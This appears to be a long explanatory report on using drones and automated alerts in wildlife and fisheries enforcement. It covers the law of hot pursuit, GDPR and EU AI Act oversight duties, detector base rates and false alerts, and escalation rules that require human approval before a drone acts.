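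The drone's status is probably the easiest point. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation mentions aircraft that can fly without a pilot. Article 111 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a pursuing aircraft to be either military or clearly marked as being on government service and authorised to pursue, but it does not require a crew on board. A coastguard drone with proper markings could therefore qualify, while an unmarked quadcopter that a conservation charity flies for a park could not.

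Before a pursuit begins, the pursuer must establish by practicable means that the suspect ship, or a small boat working with it, is inside the relevant zone. A drone with satellite positioning and a time-stamped camera should work well for this, perhaps better than a lookout with binoculars.

The pursuer must then give a visual or auditory signal to stop "at a distance which enables it to be seen or heard". A drone beside the ship's bridge can signal with a loudspeaker or a flashing light. Radio fits the wording less clearly, but in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration between the Netherlands and Russia (2015), over a Greenpeace ship that had protested at an oil platform, the tribunal accepted an order given by VHF radio. A drone that relays a controller's voice over VHF would seem to satisfy the rule too. A satellite that only photographs the ship does not satisfy it, because it gives no signal.

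A drone is most likely to fail the condition that pursuit be continuous. An aircraft that orders a ship to stop must itself pursue it until another government ship or aircraft takes over, unless it can make the arrest. Having "merely sighted" the offender is not enough. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine also treats a pursuit as continuous when different vessels or aircraft take part. But if a drone has 40 minutes of battery, another craft must take over before it turns back. A solar- and wind-powered boat like the Bluebottle would also struggle to keep up with a trawler running under engine. Russia lost on this point in *Arctic Sunrise* because its coastguard had broken off the pursuit before the boarding.

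If the radio link fails and the drone keeps following the ship by itself, it is uncertain whether the pursuit still counts in law. The test in Article 111 is whether the pursuit continues, which favours the agency, but a defence lawyer would argue that no person was pursuing the ship while the link was down. An agency can avoid this dispute by keeping a crewed vessel close enough to take over and having the drone store its own track.

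Automation matters most at the start of a pursuit, when the coastal state's "competent authorities" must have good reason to believe that the ship has broken the law. Someone in authority has to form that belief, though a reliable alert can be the reason for it. The *Saiga* tribunal found that Guinea's officials could have had no more than a suspicion when they decided to act, and that the evidence did not show that they had given the required signals. If a drone launched, signalled and gave chase before anyone had read the alert, the pursuit would also be open to the objection that the authorities lacked the required belief when it began.

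A state must also meet these conditions when it interferes with a ship at a distance. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, part of an online guide to international law in cyberspace, explains that non-physical interference can also breach freedom of navigation on the high seas. If a drone ordered a foreign trawler there to change course without a ground in the convention or other international law, its operator could therefore be in breach even if nobody boarded the trawler.

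### Sanctions that rest on a score

An agency can fine a skipper or bar a farmer from his land without sending anyone to meet him. In the European Union, data protection law limits how much of such a decision a machine may make. The law applies once the agency processes personal data, so it covers a satellite image of a cleared field when the agency links the field to its owner.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An environmental agency will normally have to rely on the last exception. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the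 article is a prohibition in principle, so the person affected does not have to object first.

The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, covers authorities when they detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. Its Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises those decisions with safeguards. The safeguards must include "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", meaning the authority responsible for the data. A fisheries agency might therefore come under the GDPR when it imposes an administrative fine and under the directive when it prepares a prosecution over the same voyage.

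The question is then whether a decision is still "solely" automated if an official clicks "confirm" on each alert. The nearest authority is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA computed the score automatically, but the lender made the final decision, so on a narrow reading the score was only preparation for that decision.

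The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* reports that the court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, provided that the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise companies could have circumvented Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The court relied on the German judge's factual account that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (judgment quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023).

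Suppose a satellite company sends an inspectorate a probability that a named farmer cleared his land illegally, and officials sanction nearly everyone above 80 per cent. By analogy, the company's score could itself be the automated decision, whatever the officials click afterwards. The analogy isn't certain, since the ruling concerned credit contracts and a forecast of how a person would behave. Its reasoning about circumvention applies just as well to an inspectorate. (Brazil has its own law on this, and bills in its Congress would restrict embargoes that rest on remote detection alone.)

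Officials may approve nearly every alert because they defer to the score, or because they check carefully and the system is very accurate. The test with old alerts whose outcomes are known is more informative than the approval rate, because it shows whether the officials reject the false ones.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Data protection law governs the decision, while the EU AI Act of 2024 also governs the design of the system behind it. Article 14 requires providers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build it in or specify measures for the user to take. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each one to a drone that responds to alerts.

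| Duty in Article 14 | In a reserve's control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the detector confuses rangers with poachers, and can see when a camera has failed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and screen design remind her that the alert may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "87%" is a measured success rate or just the model's own score |
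| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can cancel the flight and close the alert as false |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A recall command brings the drone home or lands it away from people |

These duties cover much of the same ground as the six conditions for meaningful control, but they do not mention time. A provider could give the officer an excellent screen and a working stop button while the agency allowed her only 20 seconds to use them. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed, but the argument would depend on that one word. Article 26 covers authority separately, obliging the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

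For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in drone footage, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to environmental enforcement. Under the Act, a law enforcement authority is any public authority competent to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes, or any other body to which national law gives such powers. Spain's Seprona, the environmental branch of the Guardia Civil, clearly qualifies. An inspectorate that investigates environmental crimes probably does too, but one that can only issue administrative fines probably does not.

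Even a police force's system is high-risk only if its use is on the Act's list. For law enforcement, the list includes profiling people during an investigation, assessing the risk that a person will offend, and evaluating the reliability of evidence. Software that ranks named skippers by their likelihood of fishing illegally would be covered. A detector that marks a human shape near a fence does not obviously do any of these things, nor does the autopilot that flies a drone towards the shape.

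A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. For drones, the Act leaves this largely to EU aviation law, which exempts aircraft on police, customs, coastguard and similar public duties. Article 14 would therefore apply to a database that ranks skippers but might not apply to an intercepting drone, which is the part of the system most likely to hurt someone. An agency that wants the protection of Article 14 may have to write the five duties into its purchase contract.

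The duties are not yet in force. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Armed drones and long flights in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its rules deal separately with what a drone carries and how far it may fly.

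Under section 363 of a 2018 federal aviation law, nobody may fly a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A dangerous weapon is, broadly, anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury. Some states add their own limits. North Dakota's 2015 statute bars police from using drones with lethal weapons, but not drones that use tear gas or electric shocks. Virginia bars its state and local agencies from deploying any weaponised drone, except in certain operations at Wallops Island, a rocket and naval site. A park agency in North Dakota could therefore consider using a drone with tear gas or electric shocks, which Virginia forbids, but it would still be subject to the federal rule and the constitutional limits on force.

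The FAA regulates how far a drone may fly from its operator. Its ordinary rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight, which rules out a long flight from a box beside a remote fence unless the operator has a waiver. Government agencies can also fly under certificates for public aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a standing system of permits and certificates for flights beyond visual line of sight, under which drones would fly largely automatically with a named supervisor.

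These distance rules exist to prevent collisions and to protect people from falling aircraft. Permission to fly beyond visual line of sight gives an agency no extra power over anyone the drone encounters, and the officer needs separate legal grounds for anything the drone does to that person.

### When the action was wrong

The villager who lost an eye to the intercept drone could have several claims. Under the United Nations principles, officers must report the injury promptly, and he must have access to an independent process, including a court. Superiors are responsible if they knew or should have known that their staff were using force unlawfully and did not do all they could to stop it. The manager who set the 20-second limit could be responsible on this basis if complaints about it had reached him.

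The principles also require governments to ensure that nobody punishes an officer who complies with them by refusing an order to use force. If she obeys an order she knows is manifestly unlawful, and someone dies or is seriously injured, the order is no defence provided she had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. A procedure that launches the drone when she doesn't answer reduces that opportunity.

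The villager might also sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. He would have to prove that a defect caused his injury, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive would help him if the detector or the recall command was faulty, but less so if everything worked as designed and the agency had chosen to fly at people based on one image.

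A person who suffers a wrongful automated sanction in the EU can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but only for uses on the Act's high-risk list. The right will therefore not cover many alerts about land or vessels.

A state that acts on a false alert at sea may have to compensate the shipowner, who need not show that the officers were careless. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea entitles a ship to compensation when a boarding on the high seas proves unfounded, or when officers stop it outside the territorial sea without meeting the conditions for hot pursuit. In the *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Guinea to pay 2,123,357 US dollars plus interest. Shipowners thus have an advantage over most people on land, such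 as farmers, who will often have to prove more than that the agency was mistaken.

Compensation is a poor remedy for a fisherman who has lost his only boat. In the *Tomimaru* case (2007), which concerned a Japanese trawler that Russia had confiscated, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state should not confiscate a vessel in a way that prevents the owner from using the national courts or the flag state from seeking its prompt release. An agency that applies this principle will keep a seized boat intact, or a sanction provisional, until the owner has had a real chance to challenge the evidence.

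## How often is an alert right?

An officer's powers often depend on whether she has good reason to suspect an offence. An alert gives her a stronger reason the more often alerts of that kind are correct. In environmental enforcement, most alerts may be false, because offences are rare and many harmless events look like them.

### The arithmetic of rare offences

Four numbers describe how well a detector works in a particular place. The base rate is the share of monitored events that are real offences. Sensitivity, which engineers often call "recall", is the share of real offences that trigger an alert. The false-alert rate is the share of harmless events that trigger one. The positive predictive value, often called "precision", is the share of alerts triggered by real offences.

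A line of thermal cameras might register 10,000 events in a night, including warthogs, swaying branches and people, of which five are real intrusions. If the software catches 90 per cent of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, it raises on average 4.5 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 4 per cent of the alerts are real, so an officer who sent a patrol to each would send about 23 for every real intrusion detected.

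If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alert rate, then:

Positive predictive value = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When offences are this rare, reducing false alerts raises the share of alerts that are real much more than catching the last few intruders does. Catching all five intrusions would raise that share only from 4.3 to 4.8 per cent, while halving the false-alert rate would raise it to 8.3 per cent. The share depends just as much on how common intrusions are. If there were 50 among the 10,000 events, about 31 per cent of the same software's alerts would be real, so a figure from one park may be badly wrong for another.

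The events an alert is meant to detect can be very rare. In *Autonomous anti poaching drone*, a thread on a forum for drone builders, an operator recalls two years of night flights over Kruger National Park and other reserves. The team saw fewer than eight poachers, and none of the sightings led to an arrest. This is one person's unverified account, but if it is accurate, one false alert a week would have outnumbered the real sightings by more than ten to one.

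### Why a check should be independent

The agency adds ground sensors that detect footsteps. They confirm 95 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, so about 46 per cent of the confirmed alerts are real. Another agency buys a program that re-examines the same thermal images. It also confirms 95 per cent of the real alerts, but it confirms half of the false ones because it repeats many of the original software's errors.

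| Stage | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal cameras alone | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| With ground sensors (independent errors) | 4.3 | 5 | 46% |
| With a program that rereads the images (shared errors) | 4.3 | 50 | 8% |

Two checks are independent if an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. If the camera mistakes a warm rock for a crouching man, the ground sensors will rarely confirm it, because a rock makes no footsteps. A program that checks the same image again is more likely to repeat the mistake, because it has only the same warm shape to work with.

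Whether the checks are independent matters more than how many there are. The agency would need to run five programs like this one in a row to do better than the ground sensors, even if each removed half of the false alerts that the earlier ones passed. Together the five would also reject more than a fifth of the real alerts.

An agency can measure how independent a new check is of the old detector by testing it on the detector's mistakes. If the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary harmless events but half of the known false alerts, its errors overlap heavily with the detector's. A person who sees only the image that misled the software may be misled too.

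### Gunshots in the forest

Gunshot detectors show how much the base rate can change results. *Automated detection of gunshots in tropical forests using convolutional neural networks* (Katsis, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of one neural network on two sets of recordings from Belize. In the first set, 3.6 per cent of the clips contained gunshots. The network found 95 per cent of them, and 85 per cent of its alerts were right.

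They then ran the network on all 168,959 clips from a month of recording at a reserve more than 60 kilometres away, where only about one clip in 10,000 contained a shot. It raised 35 alerts. The researchers listened to each one and judged 20 to be gunshots, so the positive predictive value fell to 57 per cent. This figure is somewhat uncertain because people also find it hard to tell a distant shot from a cracking branch.

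The fall could have been much larger. The network had wrongly flagged 26 of 3,995 background clips in the first set, and at that rate it would have produced about 1,100 false alerts at the new reserve instead of 15. The first set was probably harder, because the team had deliberately added sounds that an earlier filter had misclassified. A false-alert rate depends on the local mix of harmless events as well as on the software, so an agency has to measure it on its own site.

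Local background recordings can also improve the software. When Katsis and colleagues trained a version of the network on 600 background sounds, 5 per cent of its alerts were right. Training on 28,195 background sounds, with artificial variations, raised this to 85 per cent at the same sensitivity.

Earlier detectors did much worse on realistic data. *Deploying Acoustic Detection Algorithms on Low-Cost, Open-Source Acoustic Sensors for Environmental Monitoring* reports a precision of 92 per cent for a program that runs on the recorder, but its test set contained 1,170 gunshot clips. On 2,970 clips of background noise, the program raised 240 false alerts. At that rate, in a forest with one shot per 10,000 clips, only about one alert in 1,250 would be real. Katsis and colleagues cite a detector in Central African forests whose alerts were right as rarely as three times in 10,000.

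A detector of elephant calls typically produced more than 246,000 detections in four months, of which about 4 per cent were elephants, according to *Early detection of human impacts using acoustic monitoring*. That is very close to the worked example. The researchers were counting calls, so they could check a random sample of days by hand, but a control room cannot use a sample to decide whether to send a patrol tonight.

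City policing has the same problem. Katsis and colleagues cite a report that under 10 per cent of Chicago alerts from ShotSpotter, a commercial system of street microphones, were linked to a likely gunshot. In one year police responded more than 37,000 times to places with no evidence of gun crime, although some real shots may have left no trace. *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (2026) cites a field evaluation that found ShotSpotter had a success rate of 80 per cent, varying with the type of firearm. Both findings can be true if "success" means detecting a shot that somebody fired, because the 80 per cent would then be the share of real shots detected (sensitivity), while the figure under 10 per cent is the share of alerts linked to a likely shot (positive predictive value).

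Newer systems try to verify a shot and locate it within seconds. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes one that located sounds to within 6.5 metres on average over an area of 2.5 hectares, so a drone pilot would know where to look. Its classifier scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but the test contained 138 gunshots and only 140 other sounds. If both kinds of error were equally common, the classifier would detect about 85 per cent of gunshots and mistake about 15 per cent of other sounds for gunshots. That false-alert rate is far too high for a forest where shots are rare. The training shots also came mainly from one type of rifle, while hunters in Belize typically use shotguns.

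In a project with Cornell University, when one microphone picks up a likely gunshot, a central hub checks for a similar sound from others in the network before it alerts rangers, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *Neural network helps detect gunshots from illegal rainforest poaching* (2025). The developers had not yet tested the system in the field. Comparing microphones should remove errors caused by a sound close to only one of them, such as dripping water. But several microphones may pick up a falling tree, and the software may mistake every recording for a gunshot. A camera or a drone would be a more independent check on that kind of error.

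Katsis and colleagues doubt that real-time alerts are worth having in places like their study area. Rangers there are few and could seldom reach the site of a shot in time, false alarms would send them out for nothing, and a confrontation could endanger both rangers and poachers. The researchers would rather use the recordings to learn where and when people hunt, and plan patrols accordingly. Their argument is weaker for a small fenced reserve with a drone nearby. The British Ecological Society's *Caught on tape* reports that microphones detected far more hunting than cameras in research across four protected areas of southern Belize, so cameras could not easily replace them.

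### Finding people from the air

Researchers have twice used volunteers to play poachers at a field site in western Tanzania. For *Detecting ‘poachers’ with drones*, Hambrecht, Brown and colleagues (2019) flew a drone seven times, at dawn and dusk, over 10 to 20 people in coloured T-shirts. Three analysts then searched the images. They found more people with the thermal camera than with an ordinary colour camera, but tree cover hid people from both. Detection also depended on the analyst.

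In *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, Doull, Chalmers and colleagues (2021) returned to the site and compared human analysts with software. Over 20 flights, five volunteers at a time walked and stood under different densities of tree cover. Five inexperienced analysts then took about 35 hours to examine 1,400 still images, which the software processed in a few minutes.

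| Result | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers found in thermal images | 69% | 73% |
| Volunteers found in colour images | 40% | 14% |
| False detections in all images | 226 | 1,089 |

About 95 per cent of the analysts' detections were real people, compared with nearly 80 per cent of the software's. These percentages are a poor guide to how often an alert would be right on an ordinary night, because the researchers had placed five people under the drone on every flight. The software's number of false detections is more useful, because it would probably have been similar if nobody had been there. The software produced 1,059 false detections in roughly 980 thermal images, or more than one per image.

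Rocks that had warmed up during the day caused many of the errors, and images with the most rocks had the most false detections. The flights all covered one small patch of woodland, so the same rocks probably caused false detections many times. The software dates from 2020, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models, but warm rocks and dense tree cover are still a problem for any thermal camera.

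Doull and colleagues also report that the software missed 132 visible volunteers, while the analysts missed 331. This is hard to reconcile with the results for colour images, in which the analysts found almost three times as many people as the software did.

A colour camera can help rule out some of a thermal camera's false alerts, since a warm rock looks like a rock in daylight. But an agency that required a match in both would discard most of its real alerts, because even the human analysts found only 40 per cent of the volunteers in colour images. The colour camera is also of little use in the dark. Both cameras miss people under thick trees, so their misses overlap.

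### Predicting where to look

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching. It combines records of past patrols with maps of terrain, roads, villages and animals. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes early trials in Uganda, including an eight-month trial that sent rangers to 27 areas the model had rated high or low risk.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes larger tests, run between 2017 and 2019 in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and did not tell the rangers the model's risk ratings. Across four trials, rangers found signs of poaching in 31 to 47 per cent of the high-risk one-kilometre squares they patrolled and in 0 to 20 per cent of the low-risk ones.

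In Murchison Falls the rangers also walked further in each high-risk square, which may partly explain why they found more there. The first Cambodian trial is more convincing because rangers covered similar distances in both kinds of square, about 2.5 kilometres per high-risk square and 2.3 per low-risk square. They found signs in 14 of the 42 high-risk squares and in none of the 36 low-risk ones.

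An agency could make its camera alerts more reliable by using such predictions to place the cameras where the base rate is higher. But the model predicts signs such as snares and campsites, which may be weeks old. During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. They saw three groups of poachers but caught none. A high rating is a good reason to search a square for snares, but only weak evidence that a particular person walking through it is a poacher.

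### When a correct detection is not an offence

If 20 people walk past a camera in a night and five are poachers, a perfect detector of people will raise 20 alerts, and only a quarter of them will be for poachers. Getting better at detecting people cannot raise that share, because the other 15 alerts also correctly report a person.

Ordinary camera traps often produce masses of false triggers, according to *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers*, which describes newer cameras that use AI to report only chosen species. A camera set to report people could filter out deer and moving grass in the same way, but it would still report rangers, tourists and herders as well as poachers.

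The control room needs other evidence to tell them apart. Staff tags can identify rangers, a permit list can explain the presence of a tourist or herder, and live video may show whether someone is carrying a rifle. Local hunting rules also matter. Hunting was illegal at the Belizean reserve where the network raised its 35 alerts, so a confirmed shot there was strong evidence of an offence. It would be much weaker evidence in an area with licensed hunting.

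Many vessels carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position. When there is a gap in the signal, the crew may have switched off the transmitter to fish illegally, but some crews do this to hide from pirates or to keep a good fishing ground from competitors. The transmitter may also have failed, or a satellite may have missed the signal.

Checking a second tracking service adds little if both services use the same satellites. A radar image is more independent and can show that a vessel was there, though usually not who owned it or whether its nets were in the water. A licence register can show whether a known vessel had permission to fish, and an inspection can show what it caught.

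### The people cameras record

People who live beside a reserve may pass its cameras far more often than poachers do. If a herder walks past a camera every day and it detects him nine times out of ten, he will set off more than 300 alerts a year. An engineer would count all of them as correct detections, although the herder has done nothing wrong.

Careful verification leaves this burden in place and can add to it. If the agency in the worked example used drones instead of ground sensors to check its thermal alerts, it would make about 104 flights a night. Around 100 of them would end over an animal, a rock or someone there lawfully. The pilot could see at once that a woman gathering firewood was not a poacher, so she might never meet a patrol, but a drone would still have followed and filmed her.

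Millner, Cunliffe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the opportunities and risks of aerial monitoring for biodiversity conservation*, warn that drones can deepen existing fear, mistrust and conflict around protected areas, and that authorities may use them to criminalise minority ethnic groups unjustly. The paper draws on earlier research and a workshop of 60 specialists, which is good reason to take these harms seriously, but it does not measure how common they are.

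Predictions based on patrol records could make the burden more uneven. Xu and colleagues note that rangers find more signs of poaching where they patrol more, and that past patrols were unevenly distributed. If an agency keeps sending patrols and cameras to the areas with the most recorded offences, it will record more offences there, and nearby villagers will come under more suspicion than others who behave the same way. Sending some patrols to low-rated areas, as the field tests did, helps reveal this error.

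Millner and colleagues describe rural and Indigenous communities that fly their own drones to document incursions on their land. They argue that people who live where others fly drones should know about the flights, influence how the drones are used and have access to the data. Doull and colleagues, however, consider it essential that anti-poaching drones remain undetected. The biologist Serge Wich co-wrote both papers, and the two aims are partly compatible. An agency can tell villagers what it records, who sees the footage and when it deletes it, without announcing flight times. Villagers can in turn tell the agency which paths they use and when they move their cattle, which would help the control room recognise alerts caused by harmless activity.

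## How are verification steps and escalation rules specified?

Even an agency that knows how often its alerts are right needs verification steps and escalation rules to tell staff what they may do about an alert. Escalation rules specify who may authorise which action, on what evidence and within what time. Agencies often write both the steps and the rules as paragraphs of guidance, but a list of states and permitted transitions is harder to misread, and a designer can check it for gaps before anyone gets hurt.

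### States and transitions

A state is the stage an incident has reached, such as "alert received", "drone observing" or "patrol on its way". A transition is a permitted move from one state to another. Staff and software may make only the transitions on the list. If the list has no transition from "alert received" to "patrol on its way", nobody may send a patrol on the alert alone, even if it looks serious.

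Each transition needs six entries. For launching an observation drone after a fence alert, the evidence might be signals from two different sensors within a minute. The duty officer may authorise the flight and has a time limit of two minutes to answer. If she doesn't answer, the safe default is to leave the drone in its box. She or her supervisor can revoke the approval by ordering the drone home. The log records what was on her screen, what she decided and when.

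The safe default has to cover a broken radio link as well as an unanswered approval request, and it will depend on what the drone is doing. A drone on the ground can stay there, but one in the air will drain its battery if it hovers, may hit someone if it lands, and may cross a village if it flies straight home.

Approvals should also expire automatically. Permission to film one stretch of fence for 20 minutes does not allow the drone to follow a man to his house an hour later.

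A designer can trace every path through five or six states by hand. She should look for any path that leads to a serious action without a person's decision, and for any state that has no path back to a harmless one.

The EU AI Act offers a starting point for the log, though its minimum contents apply only to remote biometric identification systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists them: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A reserve should also log refusals and unanswered requests, because a log of approvals alone doesn't show whether anyone ever refuses. It should keep the image as the officer saw it, since investigators who see a sharper one could judge her unfairly.

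### The action threshold

"Evidence required" can be as vague as "reasonable grounds", but decision theory offers a way to put a number on it. Let p be the probability that the offence is real, C_F the harm of acting on a false alert, and C_M the harm of missing a real one. Acting does harm if the alert is false, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding back does harm if the alert is real, so its expected harm is p × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

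(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If C_F is nine times C_M, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent. If a wasted drone flight does a fiftieth of the harm of a missed poacher, the threshold for the flight is only about 2 per cent.

In the earlier example, 4 per cent of all the thermal cameras' alerts were real, compared with 46 per cent of the alerts that ground sensors confirmed. Under these weights, an alert would therefore justify an observation flight even without confirmation, but neither figure is high enough for an action with a 50 per cent threshold. The value of p has to come from local measurements like these (the positive predictive value), not from the on-screen confidence score, which may be badly calibrated.

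C_M should include only harm that the action can prevent. If a patrol arrives in time for one poacher in four, C_M falls to a quarter of its value, and a threshold of 50 per cent rises to 80 per cent. Late alerts also reduce the harm that a response can prevent. Fortune describes a program from 2012 that texted wildlife managers when an elephant's collar had not moved for more than five or six hours. By then the elephant might well be dead, so rushing to the spot could help catch the poachers but not save the animal.

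The threshold is higher for irreversible actions, such as burning a seized boat, because C_F then includes the loss of any chance to correct a mistake.

A cheap further check raises the threshold too, because the agency no longer has to choose between acting and doing nothing. Imagine a check that always gives the right answer and costs k, measured in the same units as the harms. Checking first costs k whether or not the alert is real, so acting at once is better only if (1 − p) × C_F is less than k, which means

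p > 1 − k ÷ C_F

With C_M at 1, C_F at 9 and k at 0.1, the threshold for acting without a check rises from 90 to about 99 per cent. Ignoring the alert is best only when p is below k ÷ C_M, or 10 per cent. Between 10 and about 99 per cent, the agency should check. Real checks take time and are sometimes wrong, which narrows that range, but it will still be wide for most serious actions.

The weights are value judgements, and a mistaken stop harms the herder while a poacher's escape harms the park. A park that sets the ratio alone will be tempted to favour itself, so it should write the ratio down and discuss it with the people who live next to the park.

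An agency has to rule out unlawful actions before it calculates thresholds for the rest, because a large enough C_M gives almost any action a low threshold. If the agency counts a lost rhino as 99 times worse than an injured villager, the threshold for injuring him is 1 per cent. But p is the probability of poaching, and the United Nations principles allow gunfire only against a grave threat to life, so even certainty about the poaching would not make shooting lawful.

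### Alerts in colours

RhinoWatch is a solar-aided GPS collar for a rhino's foot, made by the South African company Rouxcel Technology. It learns how each rhino normally behaves and reports deviations. The collars are on close to 2,000 animals in more than 60 reserves, according to an iAfrica account based on an interview with the founder, S.P. le Roux. They send grey, amber or red alerts, and after a red alert the reserve typically sends a thermal drone before a response team commits.

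Stop Rhino Poaching's *Smart Collars and Rhino Conservation* gives examples of the alert colours. Rhinos that fight or chase one another trigger a grey alert, and a rhino giving birth triggers an amber one. A red alert most likely means the animal is badly injured or dead, from natural causes or poaching.

The drone is a sensible second step because the collar senses the rhino, not the people near it. An account of the underlying research by Stellenbosch University describes updates every 6.5 seconds on the animal's location and whether it is standing, walking or lying down. Such data may look much the same for a rhino with a broken leg and one with a bullet wound. Thermal video can distinguish the two cases if the poachers are still there.

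The meaning of the colours is less clear. iAfrica says they show the severity of the abnormality and its resemblance to poaching, while Stop Rhino Poaching says they show the probability of an event or the size of the deviation from normal. The threshold formula treats probability and harm separately because an alert that almost certainly indicates a birth may need no armed response, while a 10 per cent chance of poaching may justify an immediate flight. A reserve that bases its rules on the colours needs to know how often alerts of each colour have turned out to be poaching, but the published accounts do not give that figure.

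The word "typically" is also too loose for an escalation rule, which must cover nights when the wind is too strong or the drone is already flying elsewhere. Launch practices also differ. ADF Magazine (2025) quotes a 2024 video in which the environmental manager of Kwandwe Game Reserve in the Eastern Cape said that after a collar alert the drone "automatically flies to that location" and sends back live video. He values the drone for keeping his staff safe, but he does not say in the quoted remarks who can call it back.

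*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) gives exact rules for warning the operator of a research drone before the herd it is filming takes fright. The software calculates the share of the herd with heads raised and compares it with a threshold that the operator sets. An indicator is green below half the threshold, yellow from there up to the threshold, and red with a chime once the share reaches the threshold. If the share stays above the threshold for ten seconds, a prompt flashes. When two of five zebras have their heads raised, the share is 0.4, so the indicator is red at the default threshold of 0.3 but yellow at 0.5, which the researchers suggest for herds used to people.

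The researchers tested the idea only on recordings of seven past flights. In the four flights where the herd ran, the score had crossed the threshold 22 to 91 seconds earlier, with an average of 51 seconds. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the operator could have prevented the stampede by backing off at that point.

Two features would also work in a control room. When the software has low confidence in its identification of every animal in view, it warns the operator that the model is performing badly, so she won't mistake a failed camera for a quiet night. The operator can also change the threshold during the flight. This suits a biologist who knows the zebras, but an officer tired of alarms could use it to silence them, so an enforcement agency should log every change and perhaps require a supervisor's consent.

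### Drones that must sometimes ask

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a University of Notre Dame research system with more elaborate rules for when a drone may act alone. CAIRN is designed for groups of drones that search for lost people. When a drone spots a possible clue, such as a hat, a large language model judges its relevance and proposes what to search next. Such models sometimes invent things, so the researchers added checks on the proposals.

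CAIRN continually estimates which search strategy is most likely to succeed. If one strategy is clearly ahead, say at 65 per cent, a drone may follow it or switch to it without asking, but needs human approval to leave it for another. If several strategies are similarly likely to succeed, the drone may switch among them but must tell the operator. It still needs permission to switch to a strategy that is much less likely to succeed.

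Another check weighs the benefit of an action against the time and resources it requires. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, but a detour that requires much more goes into a queue for a person or the central planner to approve. Separate software agents check the plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems, and refer it to a person if they cannot agree. All actions must stay within a "safety envelope" of fixed limits on height, range, battery reserve and forbidden areas, which the language model cannot override.

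The evidence is thin so far. Cleland-Huang and colleagues ran CAIRN in a simplified simulation with seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. In the search they describe in detail, seven simulated drones found a lost girl by a lake after a person approved a change of strategy. They report that the system behaved as expected but give no error rates, and they set many of the probabilities by their own judgement.

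*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more thorough test of one check by the same laboratory. A separate program uses the terrain, walking speeds and time elapsed to estimate how likely the lost person is to be in each area. It then accepts the language model's plan, rejects it or alerts a person. The researchers kept the program outside the language model because a model that criticises its own plan may repeat its mistake.

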